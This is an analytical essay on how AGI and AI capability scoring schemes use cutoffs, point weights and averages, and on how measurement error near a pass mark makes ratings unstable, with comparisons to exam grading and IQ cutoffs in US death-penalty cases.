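The 17% follows if each test score is the sum of a general skill, shared by all five tests, and a skill specific to that test, and if all these skills vary independently and equally between people. Any two tests then have a correlation of 0.5. A person is above average on a test when their specific skill exceeds their shortfall in general skill. To be above average on all five, their shortfall must be smaller than all five specific skills. Each of these six numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/6, or 17%.

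Many ordinary adults would fail a set of cutoffs that each represent average human performance. Half of them pass any single test, but only a sixth pass all five. Correlation between the test scores raises that overall figure because people with high general skill pass everything. People whose general skill is exactly average have only a 3% chance of passing all five, because their results depend only on their specific skills, which are independent.

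The problem affects several abilities in the scheme. Both cutoffs for theory of mind are average scores of graduate students. If half of graduate students would pass each test and the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, only a third would pass both. For speed, Hendrycks and colleagues give a system one point for each of ten tasks on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. They use a similar standard for six kinds of fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil. These points add up, so a system that is slow on one task still gets credit for the others. But if about half of well-educated adults beat the average on each task, a typical one would get about 8 of these 16 points. An AI system with the same results would appear to have only half the normal human ability, even though it matched a typical well-educated adult.

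The all-tests rule makes sense if each test covers a component that the ability can't do without, because failing any one test then shows that the system lacks the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they worry that AI systems rely on their strengths in ways that mask their weaknesses. Averaging the scores would let excellent chart reading make up for an inability to rotate shapes.

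If the tests are instead five samples of roughly the same skill, the rule discards evidence. A system with a true accuracy of 85% on each of five 100-question tests scores above 80% on any one of them about nine times out of ten, so it passes all five a little under 60% of the time. Its average over all 500 questions would exceed 80% more than 99% of the time.

The tests for visual reasoning seem to fall in between. Rotating a shape and reading a chart are different skills, but reading a clock is a small part of visual reasoning, and a system that fails at it loses both points. A system with 95% on the other four tests and 79% on ClockBench earns nothing, while a system with 81% on all five earns full credit. An evaluator could instead require an average of 80% and at least, say, 60% on every test. The first system would then pass, and a system that could hardly read clocks would still fail.

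### Levels and gates in other schemes

Other schemes use levels instead of points. In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sorted systems into five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the skill in question, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging overall but Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs.

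The three cutoffs are fairly evenly spaced in standard scores (100, 119 and 135), although the percentiles look uneven. The lowest two percentile cutoffs are also used for Raven's matrices, but the comparison group makes them harder to reach here, since a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in the language. Google's later proposal has no steps, and it compares systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

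Morris and colleagues require a system to reach a level on "most" tasks, not all of them. They decline to set an exact share but expect it to be very high, though below 100% because people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. Even a little tolerance makes a large difference. A system with a 0.9 probability of passing each of 20 independent tasks has a 12% chance of passing all of them, but a 68% chance of passing at least 18. The required share is itself a cutoff, however, so a system that passes 17 of the 20 tasks would miss a 90% requirement by one task.

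The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on economic and social policy, uses descriptions instead of numbers. In its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), experts rate AI on nine scales, such as language, creativity and social interaction, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information through a search engine, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels are meant to mark differences in kind, and AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

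No OECD level depends on answering a fixed number of questions correctly, so a model can't miss one by a single question. But experts may disagree about what counts as robust, and for the higher levels there is often no formal test to settle it. The ratings also describe the state of the art, so no single system necessarily has all the abilities behind a given level. This makes them unsuitable for deciding whether a particular system is an AGI. However, the OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which would be an all-tests rule.

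Broad levels can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The OECD's experts finished the first ratings in November 2024, and the OECD promised in *From PISA to AI* to update them in early 2026. Between updates, a rating doesn't show whether AI has barely entered a level or is about to leave it. This missing detail also affects work that uses the ratings. To estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI, the OECD now compares the ratings with the abilities that occupations require, so a change of one level on one scale could affect the estimates for many jobs.

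*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how steps and strict requirements interact. It rates how well developers have built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, to be safe and reliable. Each released version gets from 0 to 7 "stripes". Language models rate 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether a run stops after a set number of steps. The ratings are weighted by the strength of the evidence and by how serious the harm from a weakness could be. The weighted score runs from 0 to 100, and every 12.5 points earn a stripe.

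Three gates then limit the result. An agent that lacks a basic feature, such as instructions for running it, gets 0 stripes. One with a poor rating on any important safety feature can get at most 1, and one whose safety features nobody has demonstrated in actual runs can get at most 2. The final level is the lowest of the stripes earned by the score and any limits that apply. In one example, an agent scores 51.25, enough for 4 stripes, but gets 2 because the evidence comes only from reading its code.

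Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, then randomly varied the weights, the credit for evidence, the width of a stripe and a few related settings 2,000 times. The stripes earned by the score typically changed for 9 of the 30 agents, but the final level never changed for more than one. When they lowered the minimum rating for passing the safety gate from 2 to 1, the final level changed for 13 agents. The score hardly affected the final level because the gates determined it. This is partly because they judged the agents from code and documents alone, which limited every agent to at most 2 stripes.

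The stability of the levels also depended on the evidence. When a second panel of judges looked at the same files, 27 of 30 levels were unchanged. A separate comparison of 22 agents used a different panel and, for most agents, a different selection of files, and only 11 levels matched. Often a judge had not seen the one file that would have shown whether an agent passed a gate. Naik and colleagues handle such cases better than most by reporting a range, such as 0 to 1 stripes, when they can't check a requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues have no equivalent for a test that a grader couldn't run.

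### What extra steps change

More steps make each jump smaller, but they also put more systems near a cutoff. Suppose an ability is worth 2 points, and an evaluator tests systems whose true accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The test has about 100 questions, so the standard error is around 4 percentage points.

With a single cutoff at 75%, the systems between 71% and 79% are within one standard error of it. They make up 8/50, or 16%, of all systems, and each could easily gain or lose 2 points by chance. With four cutoffs, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, each step is worth half a point. This puts 32/50, or 64%, of systems within one standard error of a cutoff, but each could easily gain or lose only half a point by chance.

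| | One cutoff | Four cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each jump | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Systems within one standard error of a cutoff | 16% | 64% |
| Average points at stake per system | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average squared points at stake | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Four cutoffs put the same average amount at stake as one, because four times as many systems each risk a quarter as much. But the extra steps prevent large errors. If the amounts are squared to give large errors more weight, the average with four cutoffs is a quarter of the average with one. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid a badly wrong rating should therefore prefer more steps, while one who wants as many systems as possible to get the same rating in a repeat test should prefer fewer.

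These figures assume that the steps all lie on one scale, as they do for Raven's matrices. Adding another test under the all-tests rule instead creates another cutoff that a system's score can fall near, and the jump stays at the full 2 points.

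## Fixed points per ability and the total score

The size of a jump at a cutoff depends on the point allotment. The table shows how Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for each broad ability and how many they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in October 2025.

| Broad ability | Points for narrower abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
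| Reading and writing | Reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3, letters and words 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual 4, text 2, auditory 2, cross-modal (such as matching pictures to words) 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, stories and events 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
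| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tasks worth 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The project's website gives totals for the same two models, and there seem to be no published totals for later ones. AI systems have improved a lot since October 2025, so these profiles are useful as examples of the scoring rules but not as a guide to current AI abilities.

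GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from visual processing, auditory processing and working memory for images and sounds. GPT-4 could not earn these 12 points because it could not process images or sound.

### How the allotment sets the size of a jump

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the broad abilities equal weight to reward breadth, and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts results on other mental tests well, but it may not do so in AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones points out that CHC theory long predates its use in judging AI, so nobody designed it to produce a particular verdict, but the weights are a later choice that evaluators need to disclose separately.

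The weights have only a small effect on these two totals. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the score for each broad ability with its narrower abilities weighted equally. GPT-5's auditory processing fell from 60% to 33% of the available credit, mostly because speech recognition no longer counted for four times as much as rhythm. But the average of Fourati's ten figures is 53 for GPT-5 and 26 for GPT-4, close to the published totals of 57 and 27.

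The allotment of points matters more when a system is near a cutoff. A system that is slightly too slow on one of the ten speed tasks, such as copying text or reacting to a signal, loses only 1 point. But in long-term memory retrieval, 4 of the 10 points depend on a single limit, the most a system can lose on any one test result in this scheme.

The limit applies to SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI designed to measure how often a model hallucinates, meaning that it makes up an answer instead of declining to give one. The questions ask for very specific facts, and the model has to answer without the internet. To earn the 4 points, a system needs a hallucination rate below 5%. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions, so it earned nothing. (Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI definition.)

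Suppose OpenAI halved the rate from 30% to 15%. The model would make up 150 fewer answers per 1,000 questions, a big improvement for anyone who relies on it, but it would get no credit because 15% is still above the limit. Halving the rate again, to 7.5%, would also earn nothing. A third halving, to 3.75%, would earn all 4 points, although it would prevent only about 38 more made-up answers per 1,000 questions. A system that improves from 5.1% to 4.9% gains as many points as one that starts with no algebra or geometry and masters both.

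Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less than GPT-5 in October 2025, although Khoja and Hiscott thought they had not quite reached the human level. For other models, accuracy alone doesn't show whether they would pass. Fourati lists the share of correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, for several models from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.3%. The rest were wrong answers or refusals, so Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 0% to 27.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have the lowest rate of the three if it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

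Hendrycks and colleagues also don't specify how to calculate the hallucination rate. Suppose a system answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong. Its rate is 4% of all questions, which passes, but 10% of the questions it answered, which fails. Khoja and Hiscott's figure for GPT-5 is a share of all questions. On that measure, a system that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

### What one point can mean

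An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58 in the abstract and summary table, but 57 in the discussion. The website now gives 57. The difference comes from working memory, where the summary table gave GPT-5 5 points. The detailed table gave it only 4, with 2 for text, 1 for visual memory, 1 for cross-modal memory and none for auditory memory. The fifth point may have been a mistake in the summary table. If GPT-5 did lose a point, it must have been for visual, cross-modal or auditory memory, since 2 is the maximum for text.

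Even when the addition is right, one point can represent very different abilities. A system earns 1 point for planning if it can, among other things, work out a trip through several cities that fits a list of flights and appointments. It also earns 1 point for pointer fluency, which includes drawing circles with a virtual mouse and quickly closing browser tabs. If their other scores are equal, a system that can plan but is clumsy with a mouse has the same total as one that is good with a mouse but can't plan. A one-point gap between two systems could come from an important ability, a trivial one or a more lenient grader.

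### Different results behind a zero

A score of 0 for an ability can mean that the system couldn't take the test, that it did no better than guessing, or that it narrowly missed the cutoff. Khoja and Hiscott report results for several tests on which models from 2025 earned no credit.

| System and test | Result | Needed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all visual tests | Could not process images | Various | 0 of 10 |
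| Best models, IntPhys 2 (impossible events in videos) | Slightly better than chance | Over 85% | None of the last 2 for perception |
| GPT-5, MindCube (spatial memory) | 59.7% | Over 90% | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-5, part of SPACE (visual skills) | 70.8% | Over 80% | 0 of 2 |

On the same part of SPACE, people averaged 88.9%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 43.8%. GPT-5 was therefore much closer to the human average than GPT-4o was. But under the all-tests rule for visual reasoning, any score below the cutoff on SPACE earns 0.

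The Speed score hides a similar difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each has 3 points, for reading, writing and arithmetic, and 0 on the other seven tasks. GPT-4 couldn't do the tasks that involved images or sound, while GPT-5 could do many of them but too slowly to earn points, partly because it sometimes reasoned at length about simple questions.

None of this affects a plain sum, because a zero adds nothing to it, regardless of why the zero was given. Other ways of combining the scores are much more sensitive to zeros.

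### Fourati's coherence measure

Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 in total but 0 for long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia, even though its total looks close to human level. Fourati thinks a measure of general intelligence should penalise such gaps, and proposes one that gives more weight to the lowest scores.

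The measure uses a family of averages. If s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores on n abilities and t is an exponent, the average is:

average = ((s₁ᵗ + s₂ᵗ + … + sₙᵗ) / n)^(1/t)

When t is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As t falls, low scores pull the result down more. When t is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s for each score s. The formula is undefined when t is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

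A system with scores of 90% and 10% on two abilities has an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. A system with 50% on both gets 50% on all three. Fourati calculates the mean for exponents from −1 to 1 and averages the results over that range, so an uneven profile gets a lower score than an even one with the same total.

Fourati applied this to the earlier GPT-5 profile, which adds up to 58.

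| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24% mainly because it scored 0 on long-term memory storage. Its other nine scores have an arithmetic mean of 64%, and Fourati's measure would give them 59%. These nine range from 30% to 100%, but that unevenness lowers their score by only 5 percentage points.

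### What to put in place of zero

A single zero would make the geometric mean 0, however good the other scores were. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with 0.000001, which one can think of as the smallest detectable amount of ability. The result depends heavily on this number.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the later GPT-5 profile, which adds up to 57, is 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The nine scores above zero multiply to 0.00726. With 0.000001 in place of the zero, the geometric mean is:

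(0.00726 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.15

The same calculation with other replacements, and for GPT-4's profile, gives these results:

| Replacement for zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 4% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% |

GPT-5's result more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the model is the same. GPT-4's result changes even more because it has four zeros. GPT-5's result is more than 60 times GPT-4's with the smallest replacement, but about 4 times GPT-4's with the largest.

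The geometric mean also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati defines them as running from 0 to 100, but the published geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 fits a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, replacing zero with 0.000001 would give 10%. The full measure is less sensitive because it also includes averages that a zero hardly affects. It still rises from 24% to about 36% if 0.01 replaces the zero on the 0-to-1 scale.

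A number as small as one in a million is hard to defend here. The scheme awards whole points, so the lowest score above zero for a broad ability is 1 out of 10, or 0.1. A system with some long-term memory, but not enough to pass any single item, also scores 0, and Fourati's measure then treats it as having almost none.

The measure therefore makes the scheme's cutoffs more important. One long-term memory storage item, worth 1 point, tests whether a system can remember a set of things, such as 10 to 20 words, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system should recall at least 90% of them, with few wrong additions. If GPT-5 had earned that point and nothing else had changed, its total would have risen from 58 to 59, while Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to 49%. If it had recalled only 85% of the words, it would not have earned the point, and the measure would have stayed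 at 24%.

Fourati simulated a larger improvement, raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0% to 30%, and found that the measure increased substantially. Calculating the measure from the profile gives about 55%. Fourati concludes that even modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly increase coherence. But most of the increase comes from the first point of improvement, and the size of the increase depends on the number used in place of zero.

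The same problem affects Fourati's claim that the scores for the broad abilities are themselves inflated. A weighted geometric mean lowers GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning score from 70% to 19% because the model got 0 for adaptation. Adaptation is measured with a card-sorting test on which a system needs fewer than 15 errors to get credit, so 15 errors and 60 errors both count as a complete lack of the ability. Replacing the zero with 0.01 would raise the on-the-spot reasoning score to 48%.

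GPT-5's low overall score may still be fair. Khoja and Hiscott describe the models of the time as frozen after training and unable to carry what they learned from one session to the next, so the 0 for long-term memory storage was not a near miss. Fourati also argues persuasively that such a gap should count for more than 10 points out of 100, but the measure would treat a near miss the same way.

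Fourati offers some outside evidence for the 24%. Two versions of GPT-5 solved about 18% and 10% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, and 24% is closer to those results than 58% is. This evidence is weak because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human-level ability are different quantities. When Fourati applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro got 67%, although it solved only 31.1% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

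Those 17 benchmarks suit the measure better because they report accuracy directly instead of turning it into points. Gemini 3 Pro's lowest result was 23.4%, so there was no zero to replace. Its arithmetic mean was 72%, only 5 percentage points above its score on Fourati's measure.

### Publishing the profile with the total

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's whole profile as well as its total. The profile solves the problem of the system with amnesia by showing its 0 for long-term memory storage next to its total of 90. It also lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own, as Fourati did.

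A profile is particularly useful when people forecast the total. Khoja and Hiscott report Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system without any long-term memory storage couldn't reach that total, because it would lose 10 points. But a system could hallucinate on 30% of SimpleQA questions and still score 96 if it were perfect in every other way. The total alone wouldn't show whether the missing 4 points were due to hallucinations or to four slow reaction times.

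However, the profile doesn't make the jumps smaller or show what kind of result led to a zero. GPT-5's profile has a 0 for visual reasoning, and only its 70.8% on SPACE shows that it had a good part of the ability. Evaluators could solve this by printing the test results next to the points and noting where a system couldn't take the test. Anyone who preferred another cutoff or another kind of average could then start from the accuracies.

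## Ratings when accuracy lies close to the cutoff

Measurement error hardly matters when a system's accuracy is far from a cutoff, but near one it can determine whether the system gets all the points for an ability or none. How often that happens depends on the number of questions and on how far the system's true accuracy is from the cutoff, though some errors remain however long the test is.

### The pass probability

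Suppose a system has a true accuracy of p and gets each question right or wrong independently of the others. The number of right answers then follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly k right answers out of n is:

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a system has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting exactly k right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k questions. The pass probability, q, is the sum of these chances over every k that passes. On a 10-question test with a rule of "more than 80%", the system must get 9 or 10 right to pass. For a system with a true accuracy of 80%, the chance of 9 is 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.27 and the chance of 10 is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, so q is 0.38.

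The table shows the same calculation for longer tests, again with a rule of "more than 80%". The last column is for an ability worth 2 points.

| Questions | True accuracy | Pass probability | Chance that two testings disagree | Spread of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 15% | 25% | 0.71 points |
| 100 | 80% | 46% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 84% | 83% | 28% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07 |
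| 1,000 | 80% | 49% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.04 |

A system with a true accuracy of 80% gets exactly 80 out of 100 about 10% of the time, and that score fails. Changing the rule to "at least 80%" would raise the system's pass probability from 46% to 56%.

If a system has a chance q of passing each round of testing, two rounds disagree when it passes the first and fails the second, or fails the first and passes the second. Each of these outcomes has a chance of q(1 − q), so the total chance of disagreement is 2q(1 − q). This peaks at 50% when q is 0.5, where the system is as likely to pass as to fail.

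If a system earns w points with probability q and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation of its credit over many tests is w√(q(1 − q)). With 2 points available and a true accuracy of 80%, this is about 1 point. If credit instead rose evenly from 0 points at 0% accuracy to 2 points at 100%, the standard deviation would be 2 times the measured accuracy's standard error of 0.04, or 0.08 points. The cutoff makes this system's rating about 12 times as noisy.

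A cutoff gives more stable ratings than linear credit when a system's accuracy is far from the cutoff. A system with a true accuracy of 95% almost always gets the full 2 points under the 80% rule, while its linear credit would still vary by about 0.04 points from one test to the next.

### What a longer test changes

A rating is unstable here if the system has between a 10% and 90% chance of passing. For a cutoff of 80%, a 100-question test gives unstable ratings to systems with true accuracies from about 75% to 85%. With 1,000 questions, this range narrows to 78.4% to 81.6%, and with 10,000, to 79.5% to 80.5%. The width of the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it requires four times as many questions.

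A longer test makes it less likely that a given system lies in the zone around the cutoff, but the zone never disappears. A system whose true accuracy equals the cutoff is about as likely to score above it as below it, whatever the length of the test. As questions are added, the spread of its credit stays at 1 point with a cutoff but falls from 0.08 points to 0.025 with linear credit.

In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the zones for three cutoffs follow from the number of questions in each test. The geometry problems are part of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.

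| Test | Questions | Rule | Result needed | Standard error at the cutoff | Unstable zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | Over 95% | At most 65 wrong | 0.6 points | 94.2% to 95.8% |
| MATH geometry | 479 | Over 95% | At most 23 wrong | 1.0 | 93.7% to 96.2% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 503 | Over 55% | At least 277 right | 2.2 | 52.1% to 57.8% |

The zone for LongBench v2 is more than twice as wide as the one for geometry, although the tests are about equally long, because the standard error depends on p(1 − p), which is largest in the middle of the scale. But near the top of the scale, each percentage point is a larger share of a system's mistakes. A system at the upper end of the geometry zone makes about 40% fewer mistakes than one at the lower end, yet either could pass or fail.

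All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest of models on a variant of GSM8K, used 1,000 questions made from 100 templates, each with ten sets of numbers. A system that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the other nine. If questions come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 182 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 3 percentage points instead of 1.3. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* avoids the problem by calculating its margins of error from the 100 templates.

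### Errors that more questions don't remove

Some errors push the score in the same direction on every question, so they don't average out. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 81.5% and should pass an 80% cutoff, but an awkward prompt lowers its accuracy on the test to 78.5%. Adding questions then makes the wrong result more likely. The system passes 32% of the time with 100 questions, 12% with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

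The clearest measurements of flawed questions concern GSM8K. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models 300 randomly chosen GSM8K questions and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 questions as badly written and corrected the official answer to one more. One of the badly written questions is inconsistent, giving a farmer ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end.

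That makes 27 flawed questions, or 9%, although they give the share as 5% in their introduction. With a sample of 300, the share in the whole test could plausibly be from 6% to 13%. It may be even higher, because their method misses a flawed question if every model gives the official answer.

In this sample, a system that solved all 273 sound questions would score 91% from those alone. To get above the 95% cutoff, it would also have to match the official answer on more than 12 of the 27 flawed questions. A good system can do that on some ambiguous questions by reading them as the writer did. On a question that contradicts itself, matching the official answer may mean the system has memorised it. The points between 91% and the cutoff therefore depend partly on something other than arithmetic.

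Vendrow and colleagues also found that flaws in the questions hid models' real mistakes. Developers had tended to blame bad questions for the last 5% of errors on GSM8K, but the models of January 2025 still failed some simple problems after the cleaning. An evaluator who switched to the cleaned questions would need a new cutoff, since 95% would allow real mistakes on 5% of the questions.

Questions written by experts have flaws too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The AGI scheme has no cutoff on FrontierMath, but a cutoff set before the update would have meant something different after it.

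In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded MATH problems and tested 34 models on them. Smaller models' accuracy fell by 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable. With a loss that size, a smaller model that scored 92% on algebra would drop from just above the 90% cutoff to the low 80s.

An evaluator who rephrases questions to check for memorised answers, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, gets two scores. The scheme doesn't specify which score has to meet the cutoff or how large a drop is acceptable. Rewording can also introduce new flaws. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* examined questions with an added distracting remark and found that models failed mainly where the remark made the question ambiguous and had no trouble with the rest.

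Many models can answer at once or reason at length first, so a score applies to a model at a particular setting. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which sets the reasoning time automatically. Longer reasoning tends to help with hard questions but loses points on the ten speed tasks, so another setting could have raised some scores and lowered others.

A small change in accuracy can matter near a cutoff. Bai and colleagues reported that o1-preview scored 57.7% on LongBench v2 with the plain prompt and 56.2% when asked to reason step by step. If these were its true accuracies, its probability of passing would be 89% with the plain prompt and 71% with the step-by-step request.

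**Repeated runs.** Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Averaging over several runs removes this part of the error, but the part that comes from the choice of questions stays. If question i has a chance pᵢ of a right answer, the error from a test with n questions and K runs of each is:

standard error = √((variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K) / n)

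A system that always solves 60% of questions and solves the other 40% half the time has a true accuracy of 80%. The variance of pᵢ is 0.06 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.10. With one run of 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100), or 4 percentage points, as before. Ten runs lower it to 2.6 points, but no number of runs would lower it below 2.4. One run of 1,000 different questions requires as many answers as ten runs of the same 100, but would lower the standard error to 1.3 points.

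### Decision consistency in human testing

People who run exams have measured this problem for decades as decision consistency, the chance that a candidate would get the same result on two equivalent forms of a test. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, calculates it for one candidate by squaring the probability of each possible result and adding the squares. For a pass-or-fail result, this gives q² + (1 − q)², which is 1 minus the chance of disagreement in the table above. A separate measure, decision accuracy, is the chance that the result matches the candidate's true level.

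Candidates rarely take two forms of an exam, so testers estimate consistency from one. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, developed a method that works for almost any kind of score. It has three steps:

1. Work out how many independent right-or-wrong questions would give a score as reliable as the actual one. This is the effective test length.
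2. Estimate how candidates' true scores are distributed.
3. Use the binomial distribution to calculate how candidates at each true score would do on another form, then average over all of them.

The effective length follows from the average score, the standard deviation SD and the reliability r:

effective length = ((average − lowest possible) × (highest possible − average) − r × SD²) / (SD² × (1 − r))

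Lee describes a state science exam with 40 right-or-wrong questions and 7 longer ones worth up to 3 marks each. The average score was 35.7 out of 61, the standard deviation was 9.57 and the reliability was 0.848, so the exam was about as informative as 59 right-or-wrong questions. When Livingston and Lewis checked their method, its estimates of consistency were within one percentage point of the real values in most cases.

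Verdicts can be consistent on average even when those for borderline systems are close to random. Suppose the true accuracies of AI systems are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and each system takes a 100-question test twice, with an 80% cutoff. About 91% of the systems would get the same verdict both times. Systems with a true accuracy close to 80%, whose ratings people will argue about, would do so only about half the time.

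England's exam regulator, Ofqual, publishes a related figure in *Marking consistency metrics*. It is the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, which is the grade the senior examiners' marks would give. The error here comes from differences between markers, not from the choice of questions. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, discusses this chance for each mark in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…* (2019). In AS-level History, an exam students usually take at 17, the average chance was about 62%. An exam with six grades has five boundaries, so many scripts are only a few marks away from one.

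The AGI scheme also relies on graders. Hendrycks and colleagues could have two people rate the same system separately to measure how consistent the graders are, but they report no such comparison.

### IQ cutoffs in court

One dispute over measurement error at a cutoff concerned the death penalty. The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and Florida required a prisoner to show an IQ score of 70 or below before a court would consider any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for murder, had a score of 71.

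In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4. The majority held that an IQ score is best understood as a range. Florida had treated the score as a scientific measurement but ignored its known error. A score of 71 means a true score between 66 and 76 with 95% confidence, or between 68.5 and 73.5 with 68% confidence. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, there is about a one-in-three chance that Hall's true score was 70 or below.

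The Court left the cutoff in place but ruled that a prisoner whose score falls within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence, such as how well he copes with daily life. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Florida already dealt with measurement error by letting prisoners submit several scores. The majority answered that several tests can share the same flaw, so even consistent scores aren't conclusive. AI evaluators face the same problem when they run a model ten times on GSM8K, because every run includes the same bad questions.

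How to combine several scores is also unclear. Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), had scores of 72, 74, 74, 75 and 78. Alabama suggested that courts could use the median (74), the average (74.6), the highest score, a composite or the overlap between the margins of error. A lower court had found the scores too close to settle whether Smith was intellectually disabled, looked at other evidence and concluded that he was. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in May 2026 without choosing a method.

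### Ways to keep the cutoff

A scheme with cutoffs can reduce the damage in several ways. The table shows the chance of passing under some of them. Unless stated otherwise, the cutoff is 80% and each test has 100 fresh questions.

| Rule | True accuracy 76% | 80% | 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, more than 80% | 15% | 46% | 83% |
| One test with a guard band, at least 87% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Two passes out of three tests | 6% | 44% | 92% |
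| One test of 300 questions, more than 80% | 4% | 48% | 96% |
| At least one pass out of five tests | 54% | 95% | Over 99% |

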